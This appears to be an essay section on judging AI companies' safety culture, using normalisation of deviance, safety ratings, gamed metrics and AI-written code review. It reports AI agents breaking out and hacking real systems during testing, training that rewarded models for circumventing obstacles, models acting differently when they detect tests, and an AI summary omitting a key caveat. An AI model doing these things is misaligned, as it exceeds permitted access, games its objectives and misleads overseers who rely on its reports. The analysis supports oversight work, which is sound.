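The evidence for false assurance is mixed. Barkett and colleagues argue that each uneventful release makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next one. But OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had released earlier models. An assessor could test the claim by comparing the required tests for successive models to see whether companies drop any after a run of passes.

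The Hugging Face incident is a useful test of structural secrecy. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that an internal team had noticed related behaviour about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert in June. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Structural secrecy would be a good explanation if they hadn't heard what the other team had seen, but normalisation of deviance would be a better one if they had heard and by then thought such behaviour was normal. OpenAI's internal messages might show which explanation is right.

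AI companies have operated with very little independent oversight. This is dangerous, but it isn't evidence of drift, and "erosion" is the wrong word for it, because oversight can only erode if it was once stronger. Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic", and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026.

An assessor also needs a norm against which to measure deviance. NASA's boosters had a designed temperature range, whereas AI companies have mostly written their own rules and keep revising them. An assessor can still use those rules. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to AI safety experts, the models involved in the Hugging Face incident may have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. An assessor could ask who compared the models with that threshold, when, and what they concluded.

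Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are in a worse position because mechanisms that appeared separately in earlier disasters now appear together. But they also write that the three disasters shared all four mechanisms, which undermines the contrast. Because they studied only disasters, they can't show how many organisations under similar pressure avoided disaster. They acknowledge this, and accept that the evidence on AI companies is also consistent with learning.

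One proposed way to tell learning from normalisation is to look at when companies revise their safety frameworks. Revisions that reflect learning should follow new safety information, while those that reflect normalisation should follow competitive events. But competitive events are common. If rivals release 12 major models a year at random times, about 63% of revisions will come within 30 days after a rival's launch by chance alone. A better test would be whether revisions that loosen a framework follow launches more often than revisions that tighten it.

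### Did the ratings give any warning?

The Hugging Face incident is also a rough test of the public ratings. OpenAI came second of twelve companies in SaferAI's study. The Future of Life Institute ranked it second of seven in July 2025, and second again that winter. The institute's next index, which Axios covered on 7 July 2026, ranked OpenAI second of nine overall and first on risk assessment. Someone using these rankings to guess which company would have a serious incident that month would not have picked OpenAI.

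OpenAI's grade was only a C, and the institute thought even the best companies were far from adequate. But that warning applies to every company, so it doesn't help anyone decide which one to inspect first.

The written advice was more useful than the grade. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before it deployed them widely inside the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a model that only OpenAI staff could use was the main cause of the intrusion. However, it's easy to pick out the one apt recommendation in hindsight. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, but the institute's main recommendations for them didn't mention internal use.

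The three companies that made these disclosures ranked first, second and fourth of the nine in the 2026 index. They probably reported incidents because they have more capable models, look harder for problems or are more willing to admit them. Researchers who compared ratings with incidents without adjusting for these differences could perversely conclude that better-rated companies have more incidents. Adjusting for them would be difficult with only nine companies.

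People inside OpenAI had better warning signs than the ratings, including the two employees' emails and the alert in June. An auditor who had read the executives' replies might have noticed a problem in time. But we know about these warnings because something later went wrong, and OpenAI wrote that some of the early signals stand out with hindsight. To find out whether staff warnings predict incidents, an auditor would need all of them, including those that came to nothing. The total also matters for judging the executives, because ignoring two warnings would be much harder to defend if they received five similar ones that spring than if they received 200 and had to work out which two mattered most.

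### What happens when scores earn rewards

If regulators, insurers or investors start to reward good culture scores, the scores will probably become less accurate. Suppose a company's score is the sum of its real quality and its presentation, and that the two are unrelated. The correlation between score and quality is then

r = s_q/√(s_q² + s_p²)

where s_q and s_p are the standard deviations of quality and presentation across companies. If these are 10 points and 5 points, the score correlates with quality at 0.89. Once a good score is worth money, some companies hire consultants to polish their documents and others don't, so the standard deviation of presentation might rise to 20 points. The correlation falls to 0.45, although no company has become less safe. If the weakest companies do the most polishing, it falls further.

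Kroll and colleagues call this kind of polishing "symbolic compliance", and warn that large numbers of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. Organisations can also deceive themselves. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank badly, then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

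Measures of conduct can also become unreliable when people are penalised for the results. If managers at the launch company lose part of their bonus for every waiver, they can avoid waivers by making more tests optional. If near misses count against a team, its members can stop recording them. An error budget for downtime is harder to manipulate because customers notice outages even if the company doesn't record them, but few measures of AI safety have a similar independent check.

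Assessors can slow the decline by waiting until after releases to choose which ones to examine, and by changing some of the questions each year, though new questions make it harder to compare one year with the next. It also helps to keep some measures free of rewards and penalties, as airlines do with cockpit audits. A regulator that wants both honest information and the power to punish may therefore need a separate body to collect the information.

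### When AI does much of the work

Methods from nuclear power and aviation mostly assess people, but AI may now do much of the work behind a release at an AI company. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This figure covers writing code and doesn't measure who approves releases.

Suppose that in the launch case an AI agent runs the cyberattack test and writes a one-page summary. The summary gives the result as 17% but doesn't mention that better prompting might raise the figure. The head of release could then make a sound decision given what they knew, and the launch could still be a mistake. A high score for practitioner judgement would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the omission in the summary.

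Requiring a person to sign off on the agent's work wouldn't necessarily fix this. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle. The car's software had failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver. People who only monitor a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of the situation, so a signature is weak evidence that anyone exercised judgement.

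Error seeding can show whether human reviewers catch harmful changes in code that AI submits. Suppose a company plants 50 such changes, with safeguards to keep them out of the product. If the reviewers catch only five, their approval is very little evidence that a change is safe. Workload also matters, because someone who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

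The company should also assess the AI's own judgement. Small samples are much less of a problem here, because a model can repeat an exercise far more times than human reviewers could. For example, the company could run the exercise about a rival's launch 1,000 times with a model, using the same file each time but mentioning the rival in only half of the runs. If the model recommends release in 50% of the runs that mention the rival and 40% of those that don't, the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

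Asking one model a question 1,000 times is more like surveying one person 1,000 times than surveying 1,000 people once. If the model treats unclear results as passes, every copy will probably do the same, so asking more copies won't reveal the mistake. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and a new version may replace it within months.

Something like normalisation of deviance could also happen during training. Sabin reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which can reinforce the behaviour. NASA took years to accept damaged O-rings, but a model could learn this kind of behaviour in a single training run.

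People still decide what an AI agent may do without asking, what information must reach the release meeting, and who can stop a model. Companies should record these decisions as carefully as they record waived tests. If AI already writes most of a company's code, letting it also approve that code could affect safety more than any single release.
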